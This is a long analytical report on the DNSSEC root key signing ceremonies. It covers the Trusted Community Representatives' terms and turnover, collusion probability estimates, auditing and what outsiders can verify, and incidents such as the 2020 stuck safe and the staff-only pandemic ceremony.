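By May 2017 ICANN was offering airfare, accommodation and a stipend for incidental costs. The programme resembles the one ICANN uses for other volunteers, so the money comes from ICANN, which the representatives are meant to watch, without the independent body that Kolkman had wanted. Crypto officers can apply once PTI has confirmed their place at a particular ceremony. According to *Travel Support for Trusted Community Representatives*, recovery key share holders may also qualify for exceptional ceremonies, such as one to generate a new key. Representatives can still choose to travel at their own expense, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*.

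Moonesamy had the stronger argument. Reimbursing volunteers for a trip they make only for the ceremony gives them little reason to keep quiet. PTI has more influence through its power to appoint and retire representatives, which it already had when they paid for their own travel.

### When a representative has to leave

Crypto officers have no fixed term. After more than five years, an officer becomes eligible for mandatory retirement, which PTI can impose at its discretion, depending on its ceremony plans and who is available as a replacement. PTI retires at most one officer at each scheduled ceremony, to limit disruption and let experienced officers pass on what they know. If an officer resigns or becomes ineligible, replacing them takes the place of any mandatory retirement in that period.

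When several officers have passed the five-year mark, PTI applies this order:

1. the officer who has served longest;
2. if that is equal, the one who has attended the fewest ceremonies;
3. if that is also equal, the one who has been absent longest;
4. if they are still equal, the one whose replacement would do most for diversity.

Each site holds two ceremonies a year, so retiring all seven of its officers would take at least seven ceremonies, or more than three years. Retiring three would take only about a year. Someone who retires this way can apply to join the backup pool, but nobody on IANA's retired list is currently a backup or active representative.

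PTI may also dismiss an officer who can't attend at least one ceremony a year. The annual visit is a security measure as well as a test of commitment, because officers inspect the sealed bags that contain their cards. In his 2014 comment, Kolkman explained that someone would have to open three officers' bags to get the cards needed to use an HSM secretly between ceremonies. If five of the seven officers inspect their bags, only two bags go unchecked, so at least one of the opened bags would be inspected. If only four officers come, which was ICANN's target at the time, three bags go unchecked. Kolkman warned that if the same three officers missed two ceremonies in a row, tampering with their bags might go undetected for a year.

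IANA requires an officer who wants to resign to keep serving until PTI has found a replacement and can induct that person at a ceremony.

Recovery key share holders have no defined term limit and only have to keep meeting the eligibility criteria. They rarely travel, and once a year each typically sends PTI a photograph of their smartcard together with a secret phrase that PTI supplied.

These arrangements fit poorly with the DPS, under which both groups "will be serving limited terms". For details, the DPS refers readers to the original 2010 proposal for the volunteers, but ICANN acknowledged in 2014 that the proposal did not specify how long anyone should serve. The five-year rule partly fills this gap for crypto officers, although it permits PTI to act but does not require it to. No comparable rule exists for recovery key share holders.

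### Sixteen years of keyholders

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who has held one of the 21 seats, with the years in which they started and left. Counting the new arrivals gives this picture:

| Period | New crypto officers | New recovery key share holders |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 14 | 7 |
| 2011–2021 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 2 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 |
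| 2026, to November | 0 | 0 |

Only five seats changed hands in the first eleven years after the launch. Then 14 of the 21 changed hands in four years, including all seven crypto officer seats at Culpeper. In November 2026, four people remained from 2010: one crypto officer, Moonesamy, and three recovery key share holders, Ondřej Surý, Jiankang Yao and Bevil Wooding.

Counting by calendar year, the 15 crypto officers who have left served about ten years on average. Eleven stayed beyond the five-year mark, including nine who served twelve years or more. IANA traces the current rules to the 2014 review, so PTI has evidently been slow to use its power to retire officers.

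PTI's order of priority, under which the longest-serving officers go first, probably did not produce the wave of departures either. Nicolas Antoniello left El Segundo in 2022 after six years, while four officers who had served there since 2010 stayed on. Christopher Griffiths left Culpeper in 2023 after ten years, before Frederico Neves and Robert Seastrom, who had both been there since the beginning. Seastrom stayed until 2025. Antoniello and Griffiths therefore probably resigned.

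Martinez Cagnazzo describes his departure in 2025 as voluntary. He had noticed that only three of the original representatives remained, probably meaning the officers at El Segundo, and felt it was time to make room for others. He had passed five years of service a decade earlier. Rotation seems to have depended mainly on people deciding that they had done enough. Many had started together, so it isn't surprising that many left within a few years of each other.

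The turnover changed the geographical mix less than one might expect. In November 2026 the 21 active representatives came from 17 countries, compared with 18 in 2010, and three were from the United States, compared with four. Grouped by region, with Russia under Europe, the seats look like this:

| Region | 2010 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 3 |
| Asia | 3 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 3 |
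| Europe | 6 | 7 |
| Oceania | 1 | 2 |
| United States and Canada | 5 | 3 |

Africa has as many seats now as it had when volunteers paid their own fares. Travel support may still have been needed, because a person can hold a seat and be unable to afford the flight, as Moonesamy was in 2012. The countries listed for representatives are also a little uncertain, because IANA describes them as countries of residence on one page and countries of citizenship on another.

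The backup pool is less varied. Of its 12 members in November 2026, five were from the United States and three from the Netherlands, with none from Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. A year earlier, ICANN had appointed eight people, four of them American. One of the eight, Lodrina Cherne, took over Seastrom's seat, and the other seven joined the pool. NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025), a report on a domain-industry site, described the eight as a "diverse global taskforce" from four continents. If PTI wants to preserve the present mix of representatives as people leave, it will sometimes have to turn to the other statements of interest on file, and lose some of the speed the pool is meant to provide.

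Four more crypto officers, three at Culpeper and one at El Segundo, started in 2022 and will become eligible for retirement when they pass five years in 2027. Moonesamy, Ólafur Guðmundsson and Fabian Arbogast, who all serve at El Segundo, are ahead of them in the order because they are the only crypto officers who started before 2022. If PTI followed its order strictly, it would first retire the officers with the longest memory of past ceremonies, beginning with Moonesamy, who warned about adverse action in 2014. The rules would allow this, and nobody outside PTI could tell whether the retirement was routine.

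## How many people would have to collude or refuse?

Misusing the root key takes at least seven people: a ceremony administrator, an internal witness, two safe controllers and three crypto officers. The DNSSEC Practice Statement (DPS) puts the chance of finding such a colluding group below one in a million if 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. The Policy Management Authority, the committee of PTI and ICANN representatives that maintains the DPS, doesn't show its calculation. But it calls the probability binomial, which identifies the method, and PTI and IANA publish most of the inputs.

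### Rebuilding the estimate

Suppose that each person has the same probability *p* of being dishonest, whatever the others are like. The chance that at least *m* of *n* people are dishonest is then:

```
P(at least m of n) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)
                     for k = m, m + 1, ... n
```

A site has seven crypto officers, and there are C(7, 3) = 35 ways to choose three of them. If each officer independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that exactly three are dishonest is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or 0.00356. Adding the chances of four, five, six and seven gives a 0.00376 chance that at least three are dishonest, about 1 in 266.

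The staff roles offer much less protection individually. Each safe has two controllers, so that a ceremony can go ahead if one is ill, but a conspiracy also needs only one of them. The chance that at least one of two people is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. If there are also two administrators and two witnesses, the whole calculation is:

```
administrator × witness × controller, safe 1 × controller, safe 2 × officers
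   0.0975     × 0.0975  ×       0.0975       ×       0.0975       × 0.00376

= 0.00000034, or 0.34 in a million
```

This agrees with the DPS. A real signing needs nine people, but seven conspirators who stayed together could presumably do without the other two.

The other way to get the key is from its encrypted backup. The chance that at least five of the seven recovery key share holders are dishonest is six in a million, which is over the DPS's limit. But they would also need the encrypted copy, and reaching it takes an administrator, a witness and a controller of the equipment safe. This lowers the chance to about 0.006 in a million.

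The 2025 edition of the DPS adds a further route for newer HSMs. Five of seven share holders or crypto officers can rebuild a "domain key", which protects the root key when it moves between devices. The Policy Management Authority gave the same one-in-a-million figure in the 2020 edition, which did not include this route. The route hardly changes the total because it also requires five of seven.

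The estimate overstates the risk of collusion in one respect, because it gives the chance that enough dishonest people hold the right roles, and those people would still have to find one another. If 5% of people were dishonest, an organiser who approached a colleague at random would reach an honest one 19 times out of 20.

The 5% dishonesty rate has no stated source, and the result is very sensitive to it. Because a conspiracy needs seven people, its probability grows almost with the seventh power of the rate. At 6% it is already 1.16 in a million, and at 10% it is 33 in a million. Still, 5% sounds pessimistic, since it implies about one dishonest person among the 21 volunteers.

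### How many administrators and witnesses?

The DPS specifies two controllers for each safe and seven crypto officers for each site, but not how many people may serve as administrators or internal witnesses. When ICANN designed the ceremonies, *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010) required two of each per site and allowed them to work at both sites. IANA's 2022 procedure keeps that minimum, states a preference for four of each in total, and sets no maximum.

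PTI has good reason to want more than two. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, a second administrator and a second witness attend every ceremony, so with only two of each, a single illness would leave PTI short. But every additional person in a role is another candidate for a conspiracy. An attacker also needs only one of the two sites, which roughly doubles the risk. The table gives the chance of a colluding group, per million, if the same administrators and witnesses serve both sites:

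| Administrators and witnesses | At a given site | At either site |
|---|---|---|
| Two of each | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Three of each | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Four of each | 1.23 | 2.46 |

If PTI has the four of each that it prefers, and all of them can work at both sites, the chance is slightly above the DPS's limit for one site and about two and a half times the limit for both. If two of each four work only in Culpeper and the other two only in El Segundo, the chance is 0.68 in a million and the DPS's claim holds. The excess hardly matters in itself, because a risk of two in a million would still be tiny. But PTI could exceed the limit by training a few more staff, without changing any rule in the DPS.

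### When one cause moves many people

The multiplication is valid only if each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's. That assumption is much harder to defend than the 5%, because a court order, an employer's instruction or a threat could influence several people at once, including people who would never have joined a conspiracy.

Let *c* be the chance that a single cause leads everyone needed to collude or refuse, and *q* the chance that a large enough group forms independently. The total chance is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*. If *q* is 0.34 in a million, a one-in-a-million common cause accounts for three quarters of the total. If the common cause has a chance of 1 in 10,000, the total is about 100 in a million, nearly all of it from that cause. Keeping the total under one in a million would require *c* to be below 0.66 in a million, and nobody could show that threats and court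 orders are that rare.

Even a shared source of error in the screening would invalidate the estimate. Suppose the background checks are equally likely to work, leaving a dishonesty rate of 1%, or to fail, leaving a rate of 9%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of a colluding group rises to 8.4 in a million, about 25 times the original figure, because failed checks would raise the rate for everyone at once.

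The most obvious common cause is the employer, because the administrator, the witness and both controllers all work for the operator. The calculation treats them as independent. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that management, or a court acting through management, directed all four to misuse the key, they would still need three crypto officers, and the chance of getting them is 0.00376. Multiplying the two gives 3.8 in a million, eleven times the risk from seven people acting independently.

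The best argument for having outside volunteers is that they protect against an operator that has decided to misuse the key. The staff roles provide no protection in that case, but the crypto officers reduce the operator's chance of success to about 1 in 266.

That figure assumes that the staff can't get the officers' cards without the officers. Staff who had opened the credentials safe could drill the deposit boxes, and the PIN would not stop them, because PTI publishes it in its key management policy. This conspiracy would need only the four staff roles. With two people in each role and no common cause, its chance is 90 in a million. The officers would find the damage on their next visit, so against this group they serve more to detect an attack than to prevent it.

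The volunteers are harder to influence as a group than the staff. According to IANA's list, no country has more than one of the seven crypto officers at either site. The United States has one of the 14 officers and two of the seven recovery key share holders, so a government that could compel only its own residents would fall short of both thresholds. Geographic dispersion offers less protection during a ceremony, when the officers are all in one American building. They also share the same screen and software, so a good enough deception could lead three honest officers to hand over their cards.

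A single cause can also keep many officers away at once. If each officer independently had a one-in-five chance of being unable to come, both sites would have fewer than three officers available at the same time about once in 46,000 attempts. But within ten years of the first ceremony, the pandemic had stopped the volunteers from travelling. A timeline from the Finnish network operators' group NOG.FI dates the return to face-to-face ceremonies to 2022.

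### How many people can block a signature?

If an action needs *m* of *n* holders, blocking it takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals, which leaves only *m* − 1 people willing. Five of a site's seven crypto officers would have to refuse to prevent activation of the HSM, but three of the seven recovery key share holders could keep the backup locked.

Blocking the ceremonies altogether is harder because PTI can hold one at its other site, which has seven different officers. A lasting block would therefore require five officers to refuse at each site, or ten of the 14.

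Fewer people could stop a ceremony on the day. IANA tries to have at least four officers present, one more than necessary, so if only four attended, two could stop the ceremony by refusing to take part. PTI could then call other officers and try again within the weeks allowed for signing. Its own security coordinators arrange who attends, so they could leave out the two who refused.

The smallest group that can block a site is two employees, the controllers who know the combination to the same safe. PTI has more power over them than over volunteers, and it can also have a safe forced open.

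The recovery key share holders can block use of the recovery key with fewer refusals, but they take no part in routine signing. Their cards are needed only if the HSMs fail or PTI needs to set up new ones. If one card is lost, five of the remaining six holders must cooperate, so any two can block. If a second is lost, every remaining holder has a veto. This may be why IANA plans to divide the recovery key again if more than one card is lost.

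None of these refusals is a complete veto. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes on camera if the crypto officers are unavailable and time is short, or to generate a temporary key if the recovery key share holders are unavailable. The procedure doesn't distinguish between people who can't come and people who won't. Officers who refused would delay PTI and force it to act conspicuously.

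### Three of seven or five of seven?

The crypto officers could have had the same five-of-seven threshold as the recovery key share holders. The table compares that threshold with the actual one for one site, with two people in each staff role and a 5% dishonesty rate. The attendance and refusal rates are assumptions, as is the independence of each officer's decision.

| | Three of seven | Five of seven |
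|---|---|---|
| Chance that enough officers are dishonest | 0.0038 | 0.000006 |
| Chance of a full colluding group, per million | 0.34 | 0.0005 |
| The same with a 1 in 10,000 common cause, per million | 100.3 | 100.0 |
| Refusals needed to block | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of too few officers if each can attend 90% of the time | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| Chance of too few officers if each can attend 80% of the time | 0.5% | 15% |
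| Chance of too few officers if each can attend 70% of the time | 2.9% | 35% |
| Chance of a successful block if each officer is as likely to refuse as to agree | 23% | 77% |

Raising the threshold to five people would make collusion more than 600 times less likely if each person decided independently whether to take part. It would do almost nothing to prevent collusion that resulted from something influencing everyone at once, which is probably the larger risk.

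A five-of-seven rule would make it harder to get enough officers to a ceremony. At 80% attendance and four ceremonies a year, PTI would have too few officers about once every 20 months, compared with about once in 53 years under the present rule. PTI could usually find another date, but volunteers with jobs on other continents can't easily travel at short notice, and the signatures have a deadline.

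The recovery key share holders can have the higher threshold because PTI seldom needs them. They could also do more harm. Someone with the decrypted backup could probably copy the key and use it anywhere for as long as resolvers trusted it, whereas someone who activates an HSM can sign only while they have the device and the cards.

The low threshold also weakens the officers as a check on the operator, because three who agree to a request are enough even if the other four object. If each officer were as likely to refuse an improper request as to accept it, they would block it 23% of the time, compared with 77% under a five-of-seven rule. Refusals wouldn't really be independent, though. An obviously improper request would probably turn nearly all the officers against it, and they could then block it under either rule. The difference would matter most when the officers disagreed about whether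 a request was legitimate.

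## Who audits the ceremony, and what can outsiders check?

A crypto officer who objects to a request can't block it if three colleagues approve, but can tell other people. The system relies heavily on such exposure. Several kinds of witness attend each ceremony, IANA publishes video and records of it, and an accounting firm audits the operation every year.

### The witnesses in the room

The internal witness keeps the official record. According to APNIC, this person notes the time of every step and every exception. IANA also requires a representative of the auditors and one from Verisign to attend. Members of the public can come as external witnesses if they apply at least 45 days ahead and pay for their own travel.

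IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* also asks crypto officers to give feedback during the ceremony and to attest to the wider community afterwards that PTI conducted it properly. One officer, who wrote APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), spoke about the 2024 ceremony at a regional conference, for example. Kolkman's *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* (2017) warns readers that it closely resembles his earlier posts because the ceremonies were all "remarkably uneventful".

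An uneventful report like this is useful only if its author would have reported serious problems had there been any. The officers' independence makes that plausible, but readers can't test it until something goes badly wrong.

### What IANA publishes

For ceremony 62, in August 2026, IANA posted the draft script, the annotated script, video from three cameras, the operating system with its hash, and logs from the signing software, the computer and the HSM. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* also includes video of staff testing an HSM before accepting it. For ceremony 61, IANA published video of the maintenance done on both safes the day before the ceremony.

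Outsiders can check some events only through paperwork. PTI's objectives for ceremony 61 included destroying two old HSMs, but the destruction certificates in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* have file names dated the following day, so the final destruction may have happened after the broadcast ended.

Anyone can watch the ceremonies live. APNIC dates the YouTube broadcasts to 2018, but slides from the root's design team (NANOG, 2010) mention a live stream in the first year. Live broadcasts matter because the operator keeps the rest of the record. If someone at IANA later cut part of the posted video, a viewer who had saved the broadcast could prove it.

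Outsiders have nothing similar for the months between ceremonies. PTI logs and films access to its facilities at all times, but the DNSSEC Practice Statement (DPS) classes audit trail records as confidential, so outsiders see only what PTI decides to release.

### The yearly audit

The DPS, first written by Ljunggren and colleagues, requires an audit at least once a year by a public accounting firm that is independent of PTI, ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's auditor. RSM US audited the root key operation for the year to November 2023, according to ICANN (2024). Grant Thornton issued Verisign's 2024 and 2025 reports.

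The audit produces a SOC 3 report under System and Organization Controls (SOC), the American accounting profession's framework for examining how an organisation runs a service. Management asserts in writing that its controls worked, and the accountants gather evidence and give an opinion on whether that assertion is fair. A SOC 3 report is intended for the public, whereas a SOC 2 report is confidential. IANA's *Audit Programs* lists both kinds for its registry systems but only a SOC 3 for the root key, so the bodies that oversee IANA apparently get no SOC 2 report on the key.

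IANA (2026) announced that the latest audit, for the year to 30 November 2025, was the sixteenth in a row without an exception. Its archive lists sixteen audits of the root key, beginning on 15 June 2010, so no audit has ever found an exception.

In ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023, the auditors concluded that management's assertion was "fairly stated, in all material respects", but warned that people can make mistakes or get around controls. They did not list the tests they had carried out.

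The audit's scope is also limited. ICANN's description of the audited system covers each ceremony from start to close, though it also mentions the safes and motion alarms that protect the equipment between ceremonies. The auditors did not examine Equinix, the company that houses both sites and controls their outer doors. They dated their opinion 16 July 2024, so the public would have waited more than 19 months to learn from it about a failure at the start of the audit period.

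Under the DPS, the audited organisation pays for the audit, and its management consults the auditor and decides on remedies. If PTI judges that a fault poses an immediate threat to the key, it must draw up a plan within 30 days and carry it out within "a commercially reasonable period of time".

The DNSSEC Practice Statement gives the auditors no power to order a repair or stop a ceremony. Their main leverage is that they can refuse to give a clean opinion in a public report. This lack of power is more of a concern than who pays them, since companies normally pay their own auditors.

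### Checking on the volunteers

PTI's records also cover the community representatives. PTI logs each credential it creates, hands out or revokes, and keeps the logs on site for at least a year and in an archive for at least ten. Representatives must also supply documents for a background check every five years.

The recovery key share holders need more checking because they keep their smartcards themselves. Each year they send a photograph of the card that includes a secret phrase from PTI, so they can't reuse last year's picture. But a photograph can't show that the card still works, so IANA also expects each holder to bring it to a ceremony every five years for testing or updating. A card that failed just after a test could go unnoticed until the next test, and three failed cards would make the backup unusable.

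The auditors can inspect all of this, but they don't publish their tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the auditors looked at all seven photographs, a sample, or only the rule requiring the photographs.

### A broken lock and a clean audit

The officer writing for APNIC recalls that a failed safe lock delayed a ceremony by two days. Under PTI's procedure, that counts as an exception. Yet the audits cover the whole period since June 2010, so the audit for the year of the delay was clean too.

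Sixteen clean audits are compatible with ceremonies that had exceptions, because the word means something different in an audit. The internal witness records an exception when events depart from the script, while an auditor reports one when a control has not worked as it should. PTI's rules cover what to do when equipment breaks, so a ceremony can go badly even if PTI follows all of them. The clean audits are therefore weak evidence that the ceremonies ran smoothly, but some evidence that staff handled the problems by the rules.

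Outsiders can check some parts of an incident like this. PTI announces ceremony dates in advance, so it could hardly hide a two-day delay. Once the safe was open, each officer could check their bag as usual, and a viewer could try to do the same from the film and annotated scripts. An intact bag with the right number would be good evidence that nobody had taken the cards.

The footage would not show why the lock failed. A worn part and a clumsy break-in attempt might look the same on film, so viewers would have to accept the explanation from PTI and whoever repaired the safe.

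### What a viewer at home can verify

| Question | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did the KSK sign the keyset? | The signature, using the trust anchor | Their own software |
| Is this the right trust anchor? | The fingerprint that staff announced to witnesses when they generated the key | That the HSM generated it as described |
| Did PTI use the published software? | The hash of the downloaded image against the one in the ceremony | That the ceremony computer displayed the true hash |
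| Did the steps happen in order? | The scripts, logs and film | That nothing important happened off camera |
| Does a secret copy of the key exist? | Almost nothing | PTI's custody of the key since its creation |
| Does the HSM work as its maker claims? | Its certification and the filmed acceptance test | The maker and the testing laboratory |
| Is anyone acting under duress? | Visible behaviour | The participants |

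Checking the trust anchor is especially useful because DNSSEC itself gives no reason to trust it. The DPS allows witnesses to take home proof of a new key and share it with their communities, so someone who distrusts IANA's website can ask a witness they know.

Secret copies of the key are much harder to rule out. IANA scheduled a total of 16.5 hours for the four ceremonies from November 2025 to August 2026, about 0.2% of a year. Film of those hours can show that nobody copied the key on camera. For the rest of the year, outsiders depend on the locks, the seals and PTI's confidential logs.

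Outsiders can rule out some kinds of HSM tampering but not others. The root uses a type of RSA signature that has only one valid value for a given key and message, so a rigged HSM could not hide pieces of the key in valid signatures. But if the HSM had generated the key in a way its maker could predict, the maker could work out the private half without stealing a copy, and the film and signatures would look the same.

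Certification reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. ICANN's report for 2023 described HSMs certified to Level 4, the highest level of the US government's standard for such devices. The 2025 DPS requires Level 3 or higher. If no suitable certified device is available, it allows PTI to temporarily use one whose certification is pending.

### Is it theatre?

In July 2010, just after the first ceremonies, Hoffman (2010) told a cryptography mailing list that they were "just as much security theater" as many of the things its members liked to mock. The term describes measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Hoffman later co-wrote the standard for publishing the root's trust anchor. In another discussion that month, *Web expert on his 'catastrophe' key for the internet*, Donelan (2010) pointed out that trust also depends on perception, "whether justified or not", and that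 the community had wanted this kind of ceremony.

The argument resumed in 2013, when a network engineer joked about the "elders of the internet" meeting to bless each new key. In *public consultation on root zone KSK rollover*, Conrad (2013), a member of the design team, called the ceremony "wildly over-engineered" but defended it, saying its purpose was to show publicly that nothing bad could happen, intentionally or accidentally, without someone noticing.

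Bush (2013) replied in the same thread that "the more pomp, the less safe i feel". He thought the complexity weakened the technical protection, and that ICANN, Verisign and the US Department of Commerce were too often part of the threat. Conrad answered that the technical part was easy, and that protecting against "insiders, laziness, and stupidity" was much harder. He cited DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for secure websites until intruders used its systems to make false ones in 2011.

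Bush was right that complexity causes problems, as the broken lock shows. But "theatre" is a poor word for the ceremony, because the officers' cards and the separate safes would make the key harder to misuse even if nobody were watching. The word fits the broadcast better, since filming can't physically stop anyone.

The risk of being seen can still deter an employee from tampering with the key during a ceremony, in front of three cameras and several outside engineers. Tampering would be easier to hide between ceremonies, when the outside engineers are away and the public can't see what PTI's security cameras record. Conrad's claim that somebody would notice therefore depends on PTI's own staff and alarms for most of the year and, for ceremonies, on someone examining the records carefully enough.

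At least one outsider, Thierry Moreau, looked for the scripts of the first two ceremonies. He objected that only tamper-evident packaging had protected the key material between the two sites, and proposed that several people share responsibility for carrying it. Hoffman, answering him in 2010, compared this to criticising the shade of red on the theatre's curtains. IANA's 2022 procedure nevertheless contains rules much like those Moreau wanted. Couriers must be screened staff or representatives with an active role, and they should not travel together. All of them must initial the package and check the bags on arrival.

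## What happens when the key, the building or the keyholders are unavailable?

Couriers move the smartcard with the root key's encrypted backup, among other items, between the two sites. According to APNIC's account of the ceremonies, the card is kept in the equipment safe with the HSMs. Any five of the seven recovery key share holders can rebuild the storage master key, which encrypts the backup. Under the DNSSEC Practice Statement (DPS), the holders keep their own cards in tamper-evident bags, in scattered places under their control.

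### The backup and its missing half

To restore the KSK, staff would fetch the smartcard from the safe. Five share holders would then put their cards into an HSM, which would rebuild the storage master key and decrypt the KSK inside the device.

PTI's staff can access the encrypted backup but need the share holders' cards to decrypt it, and the share holders can't get the backup on their own. PTI could get the other volunteers' cards by forcing open boxes on its own premises, but it can't get the share holders' cards this way.

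The backup helps in few situations. Each site has its own HSMs and backup copy, so if Culpeper burned down, PTI could carry on in El Segundo without the share holders. It would need them if every HSM at both sites failed, perhaps because of a fault in a model that both sites used, and at least one smartcard survived.

The key has apparently never been restored from its backup. Davies (2020) reported in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that for ten years staff had solved every problem on the day of the ceremony. That changed with the two emergencies of 2020, but neither involved the shares. No later agenda in IANA's list of ceremonies includes restoring the key from its backup.

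The share holders got new cards in 2024. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) lists this among the objectives for 25 April in Culpeper, along with replacing two of the seven holders. New cards are a sensible precaution when people leave. In a scheme like Shamir's, the operator can draw a new random curve through the same secret and hand out new points on it. An old card then can't be combined with four new ones, but five old cards would still work together, so PTI has to account for those too.

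### A key that could not leave its device

In April 2023 IANA learned that the manufacturer of its Keyper HSMs was leaving the business without a successor product. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023), a Keyper cannot transfer a private key to another company's device. The encrypted backup presumably also worked only with a Keyper, so five share holders and an intact smartcard could not have restored the key without a working one.

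The news came at an awkward time, a month after IANA had announced that it would generate a new root key for use from about 2025 to 2029. PTI still generated the key, KSK-2023, in Culpeper on 27 April. In July, Mitchell (2023) wrote in *Root Zone KSK Rollover and HSM Update* that IANA would copy the key to El Segundo that week. By then IANA had bought spare Keypers and was talking to other manufacturers.

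IANA later suspended the plan because the manufacturer would be gone during the new key's expected life. ICANN (2024) announced in February that the process would restart with another key. ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) named the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 as the preferred new device. PTI generated KSK-2024 on 26 April 2024, the day after the share holders received their new cards, and copied it to El Segundo in July.

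Dropping KSK-2023 made little difference to anyone outside PTI, because it had never gone into production and no resolver depended on it. The larger effect was that KSK-2017 stayed in service longer. The DPS provides for changing the KSK after five years of operation, but KSK-2017 signed the root's keyset for about eight, from 2018 to October 2026. The pandemic caused part of the delay. According to NOG.FI's timeline, PTI was preparing in 2020 to change the key in 2021, until the volunteers could not travel.

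A device that never releases its key to another manufacturer's device is harder to steal from, but it ties the key to one supplier. To change suppliers, PTI had to replace the key, which meant that the trust anchor in every validating resolver also had to change. PTI plans to delete KSK-2017 and retire the related equipment in April 2027.

Verisign had the same problem, because it used Keypers for the zone signing key. It announced in its *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* that it too would switch to Thales, from 1 July 2025. Having different organisations hold the two keys does not protect against a fault in hardware that both buy from the same company.

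### The safe that would not open

PTI planned to hold ceremony 40 in El Segundo on 12 February 2020 to sign the keys for April to June and retire an old HSM. The day before, staff were upgrading the lock on a safe when the safe failed to open. The lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move.

IANA announced the next day, in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), that the contents were not at risk and that the ceremony could move to Culpeper, Virginia, if necessary. To move it, PTI would have needed at least three of the seven officers who held keys to the boxes in Culpeper, because the officers who had flown to California had none.

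Davies, who headed PTI, later described the difficulties the staff faced. The safe controller might have forgotten the combination or fumbled the dial, which had happened before. Repeated wrong attempts would trigger longer waits. Nobody could see inside the safe, and both the lock and the safe had features to defeat drilling. The volunteers also had flights home, and no one knew when they could all return.

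PTI decided to drill the safe. *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) described a plan to drill on Friday 14 February and hold the ceremony on Saturday morning. The locksmith set off some of the anti-drilling features and needed about 20 hours over two days. *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (The Register, 2020) described him lying on the floor of the facility while IANA staff guarded it in shifts.

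The ceremony began at 5 p.m. on Saturday, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). This was three days late in California time and four in Universal Time, which explains Davies's figure of four. The crypto officer who remembered a two-day delay was probably thinking of the same incident. PTI signed the keys and postponed the work on the old HSM. The ceremony would have met the present rule, which requires it to take place at least 33 days before its quarter begins, with 13 days to spare.

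Thresholds and spare people made no difference here, because enough officers had come and a second safe controller would have faced the same stuck bolt. The incident also gives some idea of how well the safe resists force. A burglar would be unlikely to get 20 hours with a drill in a room full of alarms and cameras, while the operator can give a locksmith as long as the job takes.

PTI published the annotated scripts and many hours of film of the drilling, from three cameras.

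### The keyholders who could not travel

Ceremony 41 was scheduled for 23 April 2020 in Culpeper. PTI planned to sign one quarter's keys, install a new HSM and replace two volunteers, but by late March it doubted that three crypto officers could get there. When someone on a mailing list for DNS operators asked whether three might still be willing to come, Davies (2020) replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that some had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of government or employer restrictions, and others could not get flights.

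ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four options, from most to least desirable:

| Option | What would happen | When to move to the next option | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A normal ceremony in Culpeper on 23 April | If PTI could not be highly confident of holding it | The head of IANA services |
| B | A ceremony in Culpeper on another date, with only US-based people | If it was too uncertain, or impossible by 8 May | ICANN's president |
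| C | A ceremony in El Segundo with local staff and no crypto officers in the room | If it was impossible by 19 June | ICANN's board |
| D | No signing of the root zone | | |

Option B relied on the three Culpeper officers who lived in the United States. Activating an HSM takes three officers, so one illness would have stopped the ceremony. An American court could also have ordered those three to hand over a full set of cards. Only one of the 14 officers now lives in the United States, which protects the key better against a single government but would rule out Option B in another pandemic.

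Option D meant persuading the operators of validating resolvers around the world to turn off DNSSEC validation at short notice. ICANN saw a high risk of widespread outages and lasting damage to trust in DNSSEC. If it neither signed the keys nor persuaded the operators, resolvers would start rejecting answers in July.

PTI soon settled on Option C. Its first outline, in March, proposed using three officers' cards, which would be retrieved either with metal keys sent by the officers or by drilling their boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on the mailing list that using the cards without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies had written that the volunteers, suppliers and auditors were broadly supportive.

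The Policy Management Authority changed the DPS on 6 April to allow the plan, and all the ICANN board members present voted for it on 16 April, a week before the ceremony. ICANN consulted the crypto officers, but they had no vote on moving from one option to another. According to the board's minutes, the two sites were "expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies", so the idea of working without the volunteers predated the pandemic, although Davies acknowledged that no one had properly defined when it should apply.

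### Four keys in the post

The ceremony moved to El Segundo because the staff lived around Los Angeles. Four of that site's seven officers sent in their metal keys, one more than the minimum. The Register quoted IANA's description of the method. Each officer wrapped the key in opaque material (presumably because a good photograph is enough to copy a key) and sealed it in a tamper-evident bag. Staff would open the bags only during the ceremony, so each officer could see on video that the key was as they had left it. Afterwards, four staff members would separately arrange for couriers to return the keys.

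According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, seven people were in the room, all of whom worked for PTI or ICANN. The officers joined a private video call where they could interrupt with questions or objections, and the auditor watched remotely. PTI dropped the new HSM and the two replacements from the agenda.

For a short time, the operator's own staff had everything they needed to activate an HSM. Different employees held the four keys, so a few people acting on their own would have needed help from several colleagues. This separation offered much less protection against an instruction from management than officers in different countries would have. The remaining safeguards were the sealed, tamper-evident bags and the building's cameras and alarms.

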